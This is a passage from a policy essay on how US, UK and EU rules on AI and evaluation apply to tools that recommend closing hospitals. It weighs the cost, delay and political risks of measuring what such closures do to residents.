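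Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, including access to critical government services and human health. Before using such a system, agencies must test it and assess its likely impact, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Once the system is in use, they must monitor it for adverse effects and for changes in the context or the data. They must also let the public comment and stop using a system that does not comply.

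These duties are a good start on the six steps. OMB requires impact assessments to use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes", which should rule out judging a closure tool by visits alone. But agencies do not have to name comparison areas, follow residents who never appear as patients or set thresholds for restoring services.

The definition of high impact does not require a decision about an individual, so a tool that recommends which veterans' hospitals to close could qualify. OMB also presumes that "allocation of care in the context of public insurance" is high-impact, although that phrase fits Medicare better than a network that runs its own hospitals.

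A closure tool could still fall outside the rules. OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and a p-median model arguably fits that exception because people write its goal and constraints. If a machine learning model forecasts demand, the rules would cover that model but perhaps not the optimization that uses its forecasts. An agency could also deny that the tool's output was a principal basis for the decision. VA has already said that no recommendation in its 2022 plan rested on a single figure.

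Agencies can also rebut the presumption in writing, and their chief AI officers can waive individual requirements, though they must publish a summary of each decision. Hiring is also presumed to be high-impact, but in August 2026 the federal personnel agency said that AI support for evaluating applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency could make a similar argument about a closure tool.

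The memorandum binds only federal agencies. States, private insurers and hospital chains, which influence most US closures, have no duties under it.

### UK guidance

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) comes closer to the six steps because it covers how to evaluate whether an intervention had its intended effects and why. It advises officials to plan the evaluation as early as possible. Its four worked examples are assessing grant applications, analyzing documents, providing a chatbot for citizens and supporting patients with a chronic disease, and none involves choosing where facilities go.

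Guidance on evaluating whole places may be more useful. In May 2026 the finance ministry, HM Treasury, updated the Magenta Book, its general evaluation manual. The ministry's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists spillovers, displacement and the selection of places among the issues that evaluators of local programs should consider. These are the main difficulties in measuring a closure's effects. A plan to close a hospital, open a clinic and add an ambulance could count as a local program, whether or not a tool recommended it.

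Both documents are guidance and leave officials a lot of discretion over how much evaluation is proportionate.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them after they reach the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties for systems used in areas such as public services from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems that public authorities already use before then have until August 2, 2030, unless their design changes significantly. The amendment also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring with a voluntary one, which the European Commission must include in guidance it publishes by September 2, 2027.

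A location model may not count as AI under the act. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but exclude systems that improve or speed up traditional optimization. Under the guidelines, long-established use suggests that a system falls outside the definition, which would favor excluding the p-median model. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticized these passages in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

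Even a tool that counted as AI would probably not be high-risk. The relevant category covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential services. *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines classify a system that ranks applicants for home care as high-risk, but not one that estimates healing times for managing hospital beds. Systems that dispatch ambulances are also high-risk. An AI system that recommended closing a whole district's emergency department would probably not have to meet the full requirements that apply to ambulance dispatch systems.

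This gap makes some sense in a law built around individual rights, because closing a hospital isn't a decision about any one person. But that leaves residents with no individual decision to appeal, so they depend more on someone measuring the results. Legislators could close the gap by requiring the evaluation in the law that authorizes the closures. Such a requirement can still fail, as the requirement to hold public hearings on VA's plan did.

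### Cost, delay and politics

Death certificates, ambulance logs and enrollment records already exist, so the largest new expense of an evaluation would be household surveys. Interviewing 500 residents a year at $100 each would cost $50,000, or 2.5 percent of the savings from a closure that saves $2 million a year. If the closed clinic has another one next door, the surveys would not be worth the expense, and the agency could rely on existing records. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* also recommends evaluation in proportion to the decision.

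Delay is a more serious objection. If each of 20 hospitals costs $2 million a year to keep open and the agency closes five a year rather than all 20 at once, the delay costs $60 million over three years. Few agencies could close 20 hospitals in one year without overwhelming neighboring hospitals, so much of that delay would happen anyway, and drawing lots for the order would add little expense. The agency should close unsafe units first and analyze them separately, because it would be wrong to keep them open for the sake of a comparison.

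Insolvent hospitals cannot wait for a lottery either. States can still publish predictions for them and list the town's residents in advance, starting with the hospitals that Chartis or CHQPR considers most at risk. The comparison would be weaker than one based on a lottery, but better than reconstructing the town's population after the hospital closes.

Politicians may also misuse the results. Opponents of a closure could quote a predicted death as if it were certain, and officials who expect this would have a reason to publish nothing. It would help to also publish the number of deaths expected if the hospital stays open, since that number is sometimes higher. An agency might also choose favorable measures or hide a bad result. Naming the measures in advance, giving the analysis to an outside body, and using data the agency does not produce, such as death certificates, all make that harder.

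A careful evaluation would not end the arguments over closures. Some residents would oppose a closure that saved lives on average, because they value having a hospital in town for other reasons. But the dispute over New York's fire companies has lasted for decades partly because nobody recorded in advance how the closures were expected to affect fire damage. A written prediction would at least have given both sides the same numbers to argue about.
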